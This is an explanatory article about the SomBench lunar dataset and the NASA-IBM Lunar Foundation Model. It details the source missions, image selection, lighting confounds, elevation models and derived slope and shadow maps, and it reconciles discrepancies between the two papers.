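# The lunar observations and open dataset behind the NASA-IBM Moon foundation model

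## The September 2026 release and the terms needed to follow it

SomBench is an open dataset that combines observations from four missions to the Moon. NASA and IBM released it on 10 September 2026 together with the NASA-IBM Lunar Foundation Model, an artificial intelligence model trained on it. The dataset holds 32 kinds of map and image, with pixels that cover from 1 metre to 20 kilometres of ground. Its makers cut them into nearly two million squares, so that all the maps in one square show the same place. Four smaller sets of labelled examples let researchers test how well a model finds craters, outlines volcanic features and scores how favourable polar ground is to ice. *SomBench* (Patil, Nyirjesy and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset, and *Multimodal-Multiresolution Foundation Model for Lunar Remote Sensing* (Fraccaro, Nyirjesy and colleagues, 2026) describes the model.

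The project addresses the difficulty of combining lunar data from different instruments. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter alone has returned nearly 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) of data, but the archives are what Fraccaro and colleagues call "instrument-siloed", meaning that each data product has its own map projection, resolution and coverage. To find out whether rocky slopes stay warmer at night, a researcher has to fetch an elevation map and a temperature map, convert both to one grid and decide how to handle the gaps. Another group will make those choices differently, and then nobody can tell whether their results differ because of the methods or the data preparation. Patil and colleagues note that earlier machine-learning work on the Moon mostly avoided this problem by using one instrument's products or a few hand-picked regions.

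Kevin Murphy, NASA's chief science data officer, said in IBM's announcement (2026) that "collecting data is only part of the job". IBM described the model as one of the first public models of its kind and claimed gains of up to 23% over widely used methods. According to IBM Research's *A rough guide for going back to the Moon*, NASA chose three initial uses: mapping small uncatalogued craters, studying the Moon's volcanic history, and looking for ice at the poles. Ice matters to Artemis, NASA's programme for returning astronauts to the Moon, because crews could turn it into drinking water, oxygen and fuel.

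Both papers have the same 22 authors. Seven work at IBM Research, and six list the University of Alabama in Huntsville as an affiliation. One of those six, Sujit Roy, is a corresponding author of both papers and also lists NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Michael Barker, a specialist in lunar topography at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, co-led the project with IBM. The other affiliations are NASA's Ames Research Center, NASA Headquarters, the SETI Institute, the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, Howard University and the Universities Space Research Association (USRA). USRA (2026) describes its part as planetary science expertise, dataset development and scientific evaluation. Twelve people share first authorship of the dataset paper and are listed in random order, so their order doesn't show who led the work.

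The lunar model is the latest in a series. NASA and IBM first released Prithvi (Sanskrit for "Earth"), a model of the Earth's land surface, in August 2023, as Space Daily reported. NASA later added a second version and a related model for weather and climate. Surya, a model of the Sun trained on nine years of observations from NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory, followed on 20 August 2025. The series follows a plan, described in Leese (2025), for a suite of open models using data from each of NASA's five science divisions. A conference abstract, *From Orbits to Insights*, presents the lunar model as the one for the Planetary Science Division. Another abstract, *Soma Foundation Model for Multi-Modal Lunar Science Using LRO Datasets*, for the American Geophysical Union's 2025 meeting, describes what looks like an earlier stage of the project, built on data from the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter.

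The new model's design comes from TerraMind, an Earth-observation model by IBM and the European Space Agency. Fraccaro and colleagues trained the new model from scratch on lunar data instead of continuing from the Earth version. CTV News' *IBM, NASA launch AI model to help map ice, craters on Moon* places it in the "Prithvi family", which fairly describes the partnership but could mislead readers about the engineering.

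### Foundation models, pixels and projections

Murphy defines a foundation model in *AI for NASA Science* as a large machine-learning model that first trains on a vast amount of data without human labels and can then be used for many tasks. A conventional crater detector, by contrast, trains on images in which people have marked the craters, and it can only detect craters.

Pretraining is the first and longer stage, in which the model learns by predicting hidden parts of the data. For the lunar model, the training procedure divides each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and converts each patch into a token, which is a code from a fixed vocabulary. The model receives some of the tokens and predicts others, which may come from a different kind of data. For example, it may have to predict slope from elevation, or elevation from a photograph. To do this well, it has to learn how different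 measurements of the same place relate to one another. No one has to label the data for this stage.

In the second stage, fine-tuning, a researcher trains the pretrained model further on labelled examples of one task. This suits the Moon because labels are scarce. For example, the set for outlining irregular mare patches, which are small volcanic features of disputed age, has only 100 training images. Each stage produces a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When NASA and IBM say they have released the model, they mean they have released those weights.

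Pixel resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so "high resolution" means few metres per pixel. A crater 10 metres wide spans ten pixels in an image at 1 metre per pixel but disappears inside a single pixel at 100 metres per pixel. In SomBench, one pixel of the gravity map, at 20 kilometres, covers as much ground as 400 million pixels of the sharpest photographs.

A map projection is a rule for turning latitude and longitude on a globe into positions on a flat sheet, and every projection distorts something. The equidistant cylindrical projection, one of the simplest, sets x = Rλ and y = Rφ, where λ is longitude and φ latitude (both in radians) and R is the Moon's radius. It preserves north–south distances but stretches east–west distances by a factor of 1/cos φ, so a feature at 60 degrees latitude looks twice as wide as it is, and the pole, a single point, stretches across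 the whole width of the map. Polar maps therefore usually use a stereographic projection, which flattens the globe onto a plane centred on the pole. The same crater can have a different shape and appear at a different row and column in two files with different projections, and the files' pixel sizes also differ.

### Four missions, and nine or ten instruments

The observations span almost three decades. In the order in which the missions flew, Patil and colleagues drew on these:

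| Mission | Agency | Dates | Instruments used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Prospector | NASA | 1998–1999 | Neutron Spectrometer (hydrogen) |
| Kaguya/SELENE | JAXA (Japan) | 2007–2009 | Terrain Camera (heights from stereo images); Multi-band Imager and Spectral Profiler (minerals) |
| Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter | NASA | June 2009 to the present | Narrow Angle Cameras and Wide Angle Camera (images); Lunar Orbiter Laser Altimeter (heights); Diviner (heat); Mini-RF (radar) |
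| GRAIL | NASA | 2011–2012 | Radio tracking between twin spacecraft (gravity) |

Three of the four missions that supplied the data were NASA's. The fourth, Kaguya, also called SELENE, belonged to the Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency and supplied three of the instruments, most of the mineral maps and half of the main elevation model. CTV News mistakenly reported that the data came from "nine instruments on four NASA missions". IBM's announcement correctly refers to four missions without attributing them all to NASA, and it credits the Japanese agency by name.

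Sources disagree on the number of instruments. IBM gives nine, as does Stanciuc (2026) in *IBM and NASA release an open-source lunar foundation model*, while Patil and colleagues give ten. Neither IBM nor the dataset's makers explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the orbiter's cameras were counted differently. Patil and colleagues list the Narrow Angle Cameras, which take sharp black-and-white pictures of small areas, separately from the Wide Angle Camera, which takes coarser pictures in seven colours. All of these cameras are part of the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter Camera. Counting it as one instrument would reduce the total from ten to nine, and both figures would then describe the same data. This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic.

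### Products, layers, modalities and tiles

An instrument is the device that made a measurement. A product is what the instrument team or other researchers made from those measurements and placed in a public archive, whether a single raw image or a finished map of the whole Moon. A layer is one such map or image as it appears in the SomBench dataset, which has 32 layers.

The layers do not correspond one-to-one with instruments. The Lunar Orbiter Laser Altimeter measured heights by timing laser pulses, and its data were used to make separate layers for surface roughness, average sunlight at the poles and permanently shadowed regions, which are polar areas that direct sunlight never reaches. The main elevation model combines the altimeter's heights with those from Kaguya's Terrain Camera, which has no layer of its own. One layer, the United States Geological Survey's geologic map, is an interpretation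 rather than a measurement. Geologists combined Apollo-era maps with newer images and elevations to divide the surface into 43 types of unit.

A single layer can contain several images. The visible-light layer from the Wide Angle Camera contains five, each at a different wavelength, and the global temperature layer contains 24 maps for different positions of the Sun over the lunar day. When Patil and colleagues compare SomBench with another dataset, they refer to its layers as "32 channels", so a channel there is a whole layer, not one of the individual images inside it.

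A modality is one kind of input as the model receives it, and Fraccaro and colleagues count 11. Nine are images or image-like grids: visible and ultraviolet pictures from the Wide Angle Camera, pictures from the Narrow Angle Cameras, and maps of elevation, slope and aspect (the direction in which a slope faces). The last three each come in a coarse and a fine version. The tenth modality consists of 28 averages over the square, taken from other maps such as those of hydrogen and gravity. The eleventh consists of eight numbers that give the square's position, the direction of the sunlight and the angle of view. The count drops from 32 layers to 11 modalities partly because many layers are reduced from a map to a single number per square and grouped into one modality.

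The dataset paper uses "modality" more loosely, so the figures in the two papers seem to conflict. Patil and colleagues report 29 modalities in one half of the dataset and 31 in the other. Their inventory lists 28 layers in the first half and 30 in the second, with 26 common to both, which makes 32 different layers. The totals of 29 and 31 fit if the record of lighting and position counts as one more modality in each half, although the paper does not state this explicitly.

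Those halves are the two tracks of the dataset, which differ in tile size. A tile is a square of 512 by 512 camera pixels, with the other available layers cut to the same bounds. It is 51.2 kilometres wide in the coarse track, which uses Wide Angle Camera images at 100 metres per pixel, and 512 metres wide in the fine track, which uses Narrow Angle Camera images at 1 metre per pixel. After a slight adjustment to the gravity map's pixels, a coarse tile holds a three-by-three grid of gravity values, while a fine tile holds only one because it is much smaller than a gravity pixel.

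The corpus contains 963,609 coarse tiles and 1,000,113 fine ones, for a total of 1,963,722, which Fraccaro and colleagues describe as "nearly two million". They call each tile with its attached layers a bundle. The total counts bundles, not separate places on the Moon, because each tile starts from one photograph and the orbiter has photographed much of the same ground many times under different light.

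## Camera images of the Moon and how they were chosen

The photographs in the tiles come from two kinds of camera on the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter. *LROC Derived Data*, a page of the Orbital Data Explorer (a search service for NASA's planetary archives), lists two purposes for the cameras. One was to show features of a metre or less at possible landing sites so that engineers could judge the hazards. The other was to photograph the poles at 100 metres per pixel on every orbit for a year to find permanently shadowed ground.

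The two Narrow Angle Cameras (NAC) take the detailed pictures. Each records all the light between 400 and 760 nanometres, roughly the range the eye can see, as one brightness value per pixel. A pixel typically covers 0.5 to 1.5 metres of ground. This distance increases with the orbiter's altitude, which ranges from about 30 to 200 kilometres.

The Wide Angle Camera (WAC) separates light into seven narrow bands. Five are visible (415, 566, 604, 643 and 689 nanometres), with pixels of about 100 metres, and two are ultraviolet (321 and 360 nanometres), with pixels of about 500 metres. These bands provide information about composition that a NAC image lacks. For example, titanium in lava changes the ratio of ultraviolet to visible brightness.

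The archive holds almost three million NAC images and more than 1.2 million WAC images. The dataset uses a small part of the archive, and much of the selection procedure concerns sunlight.

### How sunlight changes the picture

The Moon has almost no air to scatter light, so its shadows are dark and sharp-edged. Daylight at any one place lasts about two weeks, and IBM Research notes that the same feature can look very different over that time.

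Three angles describe the light in an image, all measured at the point on the ground that the camera sees. The incidence angle is between the vertical and the line to the Sun. It is 0 degrees with the Sun overhead and 90 degrees with the Sun on the horizon. The emission angle is between the vertical and the line to the camera, and is 0 when the camera looks straight down on level ground. The phase angle is between the line to the Sun and the line to the camera. When the emission angle is 0, the phase and incidence angles are equal. The solar azimuth is the compass direction the sunlight comes from.

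On level ground, an object of height h casts a shadow of length h tan i, where i is the incidence angle. A boulder 10 metres high casts a 6-metre shadow at 30 degrees, a 17-metre shadow at 60 degrees and a 57-metre shadow at 80 degrees. The incidence angle also affects the contrast between slopes too gentle to cast shadows. The brightness of an ideal matte surface is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the sunlight and a line perpendicular to the surface. If one 10-degree slope faces the Sun and another faces away, the first is cos 20°/cos 40°, or 1.2 times, as bright as the second when the incidence angle on level ground is 30 degrees. At 70 degrees, it is cos 60°/cos 80°, or 2.9 times, as bright. Lunar soil is not an ideal matte surface, so the true ratios differ, but low sunlight still exaggerates relief.

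When the Sun is high, differences in material dominate the image. Bright streaks of debris and dark lava plains stand out, while low ridges fade. The ridges are easier to see when the Sun is low. The Sun's azimuth also matters, because a crater's eastern wall is dark in the morning and its western wall is dark in the afternoon.

Lighting is therefore a confounder, a factor that varies with the thing a researcher wants to study and can be mistaken for it. Patil and colleagues warn that "models can learn lighting rather than geology". For example, if most training images of a volcanic feature showed it under a low Sun, a model could score well by responding to long shadows. It would also score well on test images with the same lighting, so researchers would discover the mistake only when they tried the model on images taken near noon.

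Latitude also limits the range of incidence angles at a site. The Moon's axis is only slightly tilted, so the incidence angle at noon is roughly equal to the latitude. Over a single lunar morning, ground at the equator passes through nearly every incidence angle from 90 degrees to 0, while ground at 60 degrees latitude never gets much below 60. Long shadows are therefore correlated with high latitude, and no choice of images can completely remove that correlation.

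The dataset's catalogue records the angles for each tile's source image. Patil and colleagues suggest using them to balance the training data across lighting conditions, to check whether a model's errors depend on the light, and as input to the model. Fraccaro and colleagues, who call lighting "the dominant confound on lunar appearance", used the angles as model input.

### Single images and mosaics

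An individual image comes from one pass of the orbiter, and its archive label gives the position of the Sun. A mosaic joins many images from different orbits into one map, so neighbouring pixels may come from different months. SomBench uses individual images to define its tiles and includes three WAC mosaics among the layers attached to those tiles.

The images in the WAC morphologic mosaic were chosen for their lighting. LROC's *Curated Downloads*, a page from the team that runs the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter Camera, dates them to between November 2009 and February 2011. Their incidence angles are typically 55 to 75 degrees and average 60, because shadows at those angles bring out crater rims, ridges and the edges of lava flows. The mosaic shows one wavelength, 643 nanometres, at 100 metres per pixel. Its makers balanced the brightness and reduced the seams, but the angles still vary across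 the map from one source image to the next.

For the normalised reflectance mosaics, researchers used a formula fitted to the whole Moon to estimate how bright each pixel would have been at an incidence angle of 30 degrees, an emission angle of 0 and a phase angle of 30. The result is a radiance factor (I/F), the ratio of the light that reaches the camera to the light that a perfectly white matte surface would send back under an overhead Sun. The seven-band version draws on about 137,400 WAC colour images and covers latitudes up to 60 degrees at 500 metres per pixel. A sharper version, at 643 nanometres only, has 100-metre pixels and extends to the poles.

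Brightness differences within a reflectance mosaic are more likely to come from the ground itself than those between raw images. Reflectance mosaics are therefore better for comparing materials, while the morphologic mosaic is better for tracing landforms. Patil and colleagues caution against treating the two types as interchangeable.

Neither type can teach a model how a place's appearance changes as the Sun moves, because each shows every place only once. The camera team does publish mosaics that keep the lighting differences, including one of the near side at dawn and one of the far side at dusk. ODE's *Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter Camera (LROC)* also describes global WAC mosaics at 1 kilometre per pixel, each made from a single month's images and showing the surface under that month's light. SomBench includes none of these and relies instead on overlapping individual images, which can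 show the model the same ground with the Sun in different positions.

### Drawing 4,000 images from each camera

The selection began with the catalogue of Experiment Data Records (EDRs), the uncalibrated images as NASA archives them. Patil and colleagues applied the same procedure to each camera:

1. They removed night images, defined as those with an incidence angle above 90 degrees, and any image whose data quality flag marked it as suspect.
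2. They sorted the remaining images into bins by four quantities: incidence angle, latitude, longitude and solar azimuth. Each combination of the four bins became one category. One category might hold, for instance, images taken near the equator, at a certain longitude, under a low Sun in the east.
3. They dropped categories with fewer than 50 images. For the NAC this cost about 1,000 images in total, a tiny share of the archive.
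4. They drew a stratified random sample of exactly 4,000 images, using a standard function from the Python library scikit-learn.

Stratified here means that each category contributes in proportion to its size. If 1% of the eligible images fall into a category, about 40 of the 4,000 come from it. The sample therefore reproduces the archive's mix of places and lighting without the chance imbalances of a purely random draw. Places the cameras photographed more often also appear more often in the sample, and latitude remains linked to incidence angle.

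The sampling rate also limits how well the procedure can represent unusual conditions. Four thousand out of almost three million is about one NAC image in 750, or a slightly higher share once the night images are removed. At that rate, a category that only just passed the 50-image threshold would contribute well under one image on average, so it might not appear in the sample at all. An equal quota for each category would have included more images with rare lighting but made the sample less typical of the archive. Patil and colleagues don't give the bin edges or the number of categories, so readers can't work out how many categories ended up with no image.

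### Features of interest and repeat-imaged sites

The team added images chosen for their content to these samples. About 4,000 more NAC images show features that interest lunar scientists, including swirls (bright, curling markings with no relief of their own), lobate scarps (low cliffs where the crust has buckled and one part has moved over another), impact melt, and pyroclastic deposits (ash and glass from explosive eruptions). About 1,500 others contain irregular mare patches. The WAC set of features of interest is much larger, at 52,110 images.

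| Set | NAC images | WAC images |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified sample | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Features of interest | about 4,000 | 52,110 |
| Irregular mare patches | about 1,500 | none |
| Photometry sites | 675 | about 7,300 |
| Orthomosaics | 432 | none |
| Published total | 11,302 | 63,468 |
| Used to make tiles | 1,107 | 54,080 pairs |

The stratified sample of 4,000 makes up only 6% of the selected WAC images, while the features-of-interest set makes up 82%. The coarse-resolution half of the dataset is therefore weighted towards areas that scientists already considered important.

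The WAC sets add up to the published total, allowing for rounding. The NAC sets add up to about 10,600, roughly 700 short of the published 11,302, and Patil and colleagues don't explain the gap. Rounding could account for part of it. The total may also include the 585 NAC elevation models, which appear on the same location map as the images. Adding them would bring the sum to about 11,200.

The photometry (brightness measurement) sites are ten places that the NAC has photographed repeatedly under different lighting to learn how the surface reflects light from different directions. Because the ground stays the same while the light changes, these series are close to a controlled experiment on lighting as a confounder. Three of the sites are Apollo landing sites. Others include Reiner Gamma, the best-known swirl, and the place where the spent upper stage of Apollo 15's rocket crashed.

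| Photometry site | Centre | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Highlands Mixed Spectra | 18.6° N, 121.3° E | 100 |
| Apollo 11 | 1.0° N, 23.0° E | 99 |
| Highlands | 1.1° N, 149.9° E | 88 |
| Apollo 15 S-IVB Impact | 0.9° S, 348.1° E | 83 |
| March 17 Impact | 20.7° N, 335.7° E | 80 |
| Apollo 16 | 9.0° S, 15.5° E | 65 |
| Mare Impact Melt | 1.8° N, 334.6° E | 54 |
| Apollo 17 | 19.9° N, 30.8° E | 54 |
| King Crater Ejecta | 4.1° N, 122.9° E | 32 |
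| Reiner Gamma | 7.4° N, 301.0° E | 20 |

The coordinates come from the site codes, decoded with the key in ODE's *LROC Special Data Record Map Projected NAC Photometric Product (SDRPHO)*. In E090S0155, the code for Apollo 16, the first letter stands for the map projection, 090S means 9.0 degrees south and 0155 means 15.5 degrees east. All ten sites lie within 21 degrees of the equator, where the Sun gets high enough to give a wide range of incidence angles. Images of these sites can't show how the ground near the poles changes in appearance as the Sun moves, because sunlight there comes from much lower in the sky.

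For each series, LROC's *Global Photometric Sequence Shapefile* gives the range of emission and phase angles and the dates of the first and last images, so a researcher can check how much the viewing conditions varied at a site. The camera team has also aligned the images of each site with one another, which is unusual for NAC products. The team's NAC mosaic of the south pole, for example, uses images that were not aligned with one another. The aligned images are well suited to machine learning because a given pixel shows the same ground in every image. LROC's *NAC PHO E090S0155*, the page for Apollo 16, cites a 1980 method by Robert Woodham that needs this kind of series to recover the tilt of a surface from several images taken under different lighting.

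Each photometry file in NASA's archive has one band for the picture and three for the incidence, emission and phase angles at every pixel. SomBench keeps only the picture band and stores one set of angles per source image in its catalogue. That should be enough for most purposes, but the light can vary a good deal within a picture of rough ground, and users who need that detail have to return to the original files.

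The camera team released two more photometry sites while Patil and colleagues were writing, too late to be included. One of the two may be the site described in LROC's *NAC PHO E223S3203*, which is not among the ten included sites. It is at an unnamed new 70-metre crater, about 22 degrees south.

### From 11,302 images to 1,107

Fewer than one in ten of the selected NAC images went into the pretraining tiles. The dataset paper gives 1,107, which equals the 675 photometry images plus the 432 orthomosaics. An orthomosaic is a merged pair of images corrected for the shape of the terrain, and each one here matches a NAC elevation model of the same ground. The fine track does not use the stratified sample of 4,000 images, the 4,000 images of special features or the 1,500 of irregular mare patches.

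Fraccaro and colleagues explain that they restricted the fine track to these two sources so that each tile would have a matching elevation model with 3-metre pixels, where the global model has 60-metre pixels. Ordinary NAC images are harder to align with elevation data because they can be tens of metres out of position. Such an error hardly matters at 100 metres per pixel, but at 1 metre per pixel it would put a crater's rim in the photograph over its floor in the elevation map, and the model would learn a false relationship between the two.

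The restriction improved accuracy but reduced variety. The sampling procedure meant to spread the NAC images over the Moon and over lighting conditions has no effect on the fine track. Of the 1,107 sources, 61% show the same ten places, and the rest show ground that the camera team had picked for stereo imaging. Each source yields about 900 tiles on average, compared with about 18 for each WAC pair (one visible and one ultraviolet image taken together), so these few images supply just over half of the corpus. SomBench's selection of 11,302 NAC images from across the Moon is therefore a poor guide to the images used for pretraining.

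The coarse track's tiles came from 54,080 WAC pairs, about 85% of the 63,468 selected images if each image corresponds to one pair. Patil and colleagues don't explain what happened to the rest. Some may have been excluded because tiles away from the poles needed complete visible, ultraviolet and elevation data.

The model paper reports 1,095 NAC frames for the fine track, 12 fewer than the 1,107 in the dataset paper, although both report the same number of tiles. Neither paper explains the difference. Twelve of the 1,107 images may have produced no usable tiles, but the dataset paper describes the finished tiles as coming from 1,107 images, which makes this less likely.

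That leaves 10,195 selected NAC images outside the pretraining tiles. Some of the irregular mare patch images presumably supplied the 130 labelled squares of the volcanic test set. The rest have no documented release in processed form. Patil and colleagues describe the released files as the tiles, two catalogues of those tiles and the four test sets. In Amazon's registry of open data, NASA describes the public copy as the "final version" but doesn't list its contents, so it could include the images even though their release isn't documented.

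The uncalibrated originals are public in NASA's Planetary Data System, and anyone can calibrate and project them with the same free software. Knowing which ones to download is harder, because the dataset paper does not list the selected images. Without the bin edges and the random seed, a researcher who repeated the four steps would get a similar sample of 4,000 but not the same one.

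## Elevation, slope and permanent shadow

Every tile in SomBench includes a height map. In a photograph, a slope that faces away from the Sun can look the same as level ground made of darker material, and the heights help tell them apart. The heights come from a laser on the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, a stereo camera on Kaguya, and stereo pairs of NAC images. The maps of slope, average sunlight and permanent shadow are calculated from heights, so any errors in the heights carry over to them.

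### Heights from laser pulses

The Lunar Orbiter Laser Altimeter (LOLA) fires pulses of infrared light at the ground and times their return. The distance to the ground is ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. From an altitude of 50 kilometres, the round trip takes a third of a millisecond. *Summary of the Results from the Lunar Orbiter Laser Altimeter* (Smith, Zuber and colleagues, 2016) gives the precision over flat ground as about 10 centimetres, which requires timing the light to within a billionth of a second.

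To turn a distance into a height, the LOLA team also has to know where the orbiter was. The GRAIL mission produced a better map of the Moon's gravity, which makes it possible to reconstruct the orbit more accurately. According to Smith and colleagues, this largely removed the systematic errors in the laser tracks. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the ground between the tracks, where the laser took no measurements.

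The laser fires 28 times a second, and an optical element splits each pulse into five beams. The beams trace five parallel height profiles in a strip about 50 metres wide, according to NASA's *Lunar Orbiter Laser Altimeter*. Each spot of light is about 5 metres across, and from 50 kilometres up successive pulses land 57 metres apart. *Lunar Orbiter Laser Altimeter (LOLA) Data*, a summary of the first seven years, reports 4.1 billion pulses and nearly 7 billion located points, about a third of the number five beams could have produced. It gives the error in a point's position as 0.5 metres vertically and 10 metres overall.

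The team measures heights from a sphere with a radius of 1,737.4 kilometres. The lowest point on the Moon, in a small crater inside the crater Antoniadi, is 9,129 metres below that sphere, and the highest is 10,792 metres above it. SomBench limits its elevation values to between −9,500 and 10,800 metres, a range slightly wider than that of the real terrain.

Coverage is densest near the poles because the orbiter passes close to both on every orbit, and its tracks spread out towards the equator. The laser data behind SomBench's main elevation model typically include about 70 tracks per one-degree square. At the equator, where such a square is 30 kilometres wide, that is one 50-metre strip about every 430 metres. The north has fewer measurements than the south because the orbiter moved to an elliptical orbit in December 2011 to save fuel, and it then usually flew too high over the northern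 hemisphere for the laser to work.

### Heights from pairs of photographs

Stereo imaging provides heights for the ground between laser tracks. Two pictures of the same place taken from different directions show high ground shifted relative to low ground. If the pictures are taken at angles a and b from the vertical, on opposite sides, a point of height h shifts by h(tan a + tan b). With both angles at 15 degrees, the top of a 10-metre hill shifts by 5.4 metres. Software finds matching patches in the two pictures, measures the shift and converts it to height.

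Kaguya's Terrain Camera took its stereo pictures at 10 metres per pixel, so that 10-metre hill would shift by only half a pixel. The accuracy of the heights therefore depends heavily on how well the software matches patches to a fraction of a pixel. JAXA's *SLDEM2013 is released from the Kaguya (SELENE) data archive* gives an accuracy of about 10 metres or better for an earlier elevation model made mainly from these pictures. Cheng, Ansar and Iwashita (2024), in *Kaguya Terrian Camera DEM Improvement*, tested a new matching method and found its heights about five times as accurate as those from traditional matching, but SomBench's elevation model predates that work.

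Stereo models cover the surface continuously wherever the matching succeeds, but a whole model can sit slightly too high, too low or off to one side if the spacecraft's position or the camera's pointing is wrong. The laser heights are sparse but well located. In *A new lunar digital elevation model from the Lunar Orbiter Laser Altimeter*, Barker, Neumann and colleagues (2015) combined the two into SLDEM2015, SomBench's main elevation model. They used 43,200 Terrain Camera models, one for each one-degree square between 60 degrees north and 60 degrees south, and 4.5 billion laser heights, or about 100,000 per square.

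According to USGS's *Moon LRO LOLA* (2015), the team merged the data by first fitting each stereo model to all the laser heights in its square, using a correction with five adjustable numbers. The laser tracks in a square date from different times over about four years, so their individual errors nearly cancel, and the correction mainly removes Kaguya's errors. The team then used the corrected stereo model to find the errors in each laser track, which were typically less than 10 metres horizontally and 1 metre vertically. The fitting raised the share of stereo models that agreed with the laser to within 5 metres (as a root-mean-square difference) from about half to about 90%.

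The merged model has pixels of about 60 metres and a typical vertical accuracy of 3 to 4 metres. The 2015 paper describes it as free of interpolation, meaning that no gaps are filled with heights estimated from surrounding measurements. But USGS reports that the team removed the worst seams by replacing about 1% of the squares (some 430) with laser-only heights and interpolating across the gaps. Patil and colleagues list nothing in SomBench's catalogue that would identify these squares.

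The NAC stereo models work on the same principle but use much sharper images. The camera team makes them from pairs of images with pixels about a metre wide and aligns them with the laser heights. The models' pixels are 2 to 5 metres wide, and heights within one model are usually consistent to better than the width of a pixel. Accuracy varies with the orbiter's altitude, the angle between the two views and the texture of the ground, since featureless ground gives the software little to match. SomBench uses 585 of these models and averages the heights where several overlap.

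SLDEM2015 provides a 9 by 9 grid of heights for each fine tile, while a NAC stereo model provides a 171 by 171 grid. Every fine tile was meant to have a matching stereo model, but Patil and colleagues count 999,824 stereo model files for 1,000,113 tiles, so 289 tiles appear to lack one.

### The laser-only maps near the poles

SLDEM2015 stops at 60 degrees north and south, and the polar regions beyond make up 13% of the Moon's surface. For those regions, Patil and colleagues list a laser-only map, also with 60-metre pixels. Their coverage table labels the whole 60-metre layer "SLDEM2015", which is misleading at high latitudes. The layer has no gaps even in tiles well beyond 60 degrees, so the heights there presumably come from the laser-only map.

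| Elevation source | Pixel width | Error in height | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLDEM2015 (laser and Kaguya stereo) | 60 m | typically 3 to 4 m | 60° S to 60° N |
| LOLA polar maps | 60 m | small near laser spots, larger in the gaps | 60° to 90°, both poles |
| NAC stereo models | about 2 to 5 m | less than a pixel within one model | 585 separate models |

Barker, Mazarico and colleagues rebuilt the southern polar maps in *A New View of the Lunar South Pole*. Small errors in the orbit had left neighbouring tracks slightly misaligned, which produced false ridges and steps in the terrain. They removed 2% of the tracks at a time, shifted each removed track until it best matched a map made from the others, and went through the whole set five times. This reduced the height difference between laser spots less than a metre apart on steep ground from about 4 metres to about 0.4 metres.

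No adjustment can supply heights that the laser never measured. Even in their 20-metre map of the area within 10 degrees of the south pole, only 15% to 75% of pixels contain at least one laser spot, depending on location. Interpolation fills the rest with smooth surfaces. In *Enhanced Topography Models for Selected Lunar South Pole Regions with Shape-from-Shading*, Bertone, McKenna and colleagues (2026) compared laser-only maps with versions that also used the shading in NAC images. The laser-only maps showed more ground with slopes below 20 degrees, especially when slope was measured over short distances. They would therefore tend to overestimate how much ground is safe for landing.

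### Slope and aspect

Slope is the steepness of the ground. If z is height, x the distance east and y the distance north, then

slope = arctan √((∂z/∂x)² + (∂z/∂y)²)

and aspect is the direction opposite to the steepest climb, in degrees clockwise from north. Suppose the ground rises 15 metres over a 60-metre pixel towards the east and 20 metres towards the north. The slope is 22.6 degrees and the aspect is 217 degrees, roughly south-west.

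Slope depends on the distance over which it is calculated. A crater 30 metres wide and 5 metres deep has walls that average 18 degrees, but it disappears inside a 60-metre pixel. An area with a slope of 5 degrees in the coarse layer can therefore contain much steeper ground in the fine layer. The effect of elevation errors also depends on distance. On level ground, a relative error of 3 metres between neighbouring 60-metre pixels creates a false slope of about 3 degrees. On a 3-metre grid, an error of only 1 metre would create a false slope of 18 degrees.

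Aspect also causes problems because compass directions wrap around. Two slopes facing 359 degrees and 1 degree both face almost exactly north, yet the average of 359 and 1 is 180, which is south. Software takes averages like this whenever it resamples a map to a new grid. Training a model on raw angles would cause similar trouble, because a prediction of 1 degree for a true value of 359 would count as an error of 358 degrees instead of 2.

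SomBench avoids this by storing the sine and cosine of the angle as two separate images:

| Aspect | Sine | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 359° | −0.017 | 0.9998 |
| 1° | 0.017 | 0.9998 |
| Average | 0 | 0.9998 |

A sine of 0 with a positive cosine correctly indicates north. Averaging can still fail where east-facing and west-facing slopes cancel, because a sine and cosine of 0 give no direction, though this is arguably accurate for a ridge. Level ground also has no aspect, and on nearly level ground small height errors can make the calculated aspect point in any direction, so aspect is best read together with slope.

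### Roughness and laser brightness

Two more layers are calculated directly from the laser measurements, not from an elevation map. For roughness, researchers fit a plane to the five spots from a single pulse and take the standard deviation of the heights around it. A smooth, steep hillside has almost no roughness because the plane tilts with the hill. An error in the orbiter's position shifts all five heights together, so it hardly affects the result.

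The spots span about 50 metres, and the roughness map applies only to that scale. Barker and colleagues calculated roughness near the south pole over several longer distances and found that the same ground can rank very differently from one distance to another. The floor of Amundsen crater is relatively smooth over 1,600 metres but rough over 200, because it is full of craters less than 400 metres wide. They suspect that debris from a distant impact dug many of those small craters.

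SomBench's roughness map has 1-kilometre pixels, so each fine tile gets at most one value, and about 13% get none. Patil and colleagues don't explain the gaps, but the wide spacing of laser tracks away from the poles would produce them.

The second layer is albedo, or how much light the ground reflects, at the laser's wavelength of 1064 nanometres. LOLA measures the energy of each returning pulse as well as its travel time. The laser supplies its own light, so the measurement works at night and on crater floors that sunlight never reaches. The light also comes from almost exactly the direction of the detector, so the phase angle is practically zero everywhere and no shadows are visible. Researchers can therefore compare the reflectance of a sunlit ridge and a dark crater floor directly, which they can't do with ordinary photographs.

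Smith and colleagues report that several polar craters are unusually bright, which may indicate water ice. The brightness could also come from freshly exposed soil, which landslides keep uncovering on steep crater walls. The albedo map has 1-kilometre pixels and covers each hemisphere from 50 degrees latitude to the pole, but SomBench attaches it only to its polar tiles, which make up less than 1% of either track.

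### Calculating sunlight and shadow

The Moon's axis is tilted by only 1.54 degrees, according to LROC's *South Pole Illumination Map*, compared with 23.5 degrees for the Earth's. At the poles, the centre of the Sun therefore never rises more than about 1.5 degrees above a level horizon. A ridge a little over 30 metres high and a kilometre away would hide the Sun completely. At 80 degrees latitude, where the Sun climbs to about 11.5 degrees, the ridge would need to be more than 200 metres high.

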